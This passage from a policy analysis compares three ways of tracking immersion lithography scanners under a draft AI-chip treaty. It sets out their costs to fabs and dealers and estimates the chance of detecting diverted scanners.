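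The notice period would add little delay, since it could run while engineers dismantled the scanner. Assuming a visit to check the serial numbers costs $20,000, checking 150 resales a year would cost $3 million. Dealers would mind the loss of secrecy more, because their business depends on knowing who is selling and at what price. The verification body could ask for the buyer, the site and the serial numbers, but not the price. Some small dealers would probably stop trading immersion scanners anyway, which would make audits easier but leave sellers with fewer bidders. This scope would still miss direct sales between fabs, as well as dealers in countries that don't issue licences.

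The third scope adds a one-time declaration of every immersion scanner and spare lens. Inspectors could check a random sample of these. If owners declared 1,700 scanners and five of the entries were false, checking 630 would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the five.

Fabs would bear most of this cost. A list of their scanners would help competitors estimate their capacity, so the register would have to be confidential. Stopping a fast scanner for half a day to read its lens number would cost about 3,300 wafer exposures:

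275 × 12 = 3,300

Inspectors could avoid most of that by reading the number during routine servicing, which happens about every six months. The draft treaty gives owners of AI chips 120 days to register them. Meeting the same deadline for scanners would require some fabs to stop production.

The undocumented lenses alone would probably make the first declaration fail the strict test. An amnesty for late declarations would help, because without one, an owner who found an old lens in a warehouse after the deadline would have a reason to keep quiet.

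The chances in the table are judgements, not measurements. They apply to unconnected diversions of existing scanners from states that cooperate.

| Scope | Cost to fabs | Cost to dealers | Chance of noticing each diverted scanner | Chance of noticing a loss of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sales only | Almost none | None | 5% | 23% |
| Plus licensed dealers | A little paperwork | Audits, notice and less secrecy | 20% | 67% |
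| Plus a one-time declaration | Disclosure, inspections, some downtime | Declaration of stock | 50% | 97% |

Only the third scope meets the 90 percent goal for the strict agreement. The second would be enough for an agreement that could still work with thirty scanners missing, since the chance of noticing that at least one was gone would be above 99 percent.

Scanners that leave in lots are the remaining problem. If five scanners left together and inspectors either noticed the whole lot or missed it, they would have only an even chance of noticing under the third scope. Raising that chance to 90 percent would mean checking nearly every lens at every six-monthly service, or about 3,400 readings a year. Service engineers could take the readings, with inspectors attending a random share, as long as the fabs still let the engineers in.
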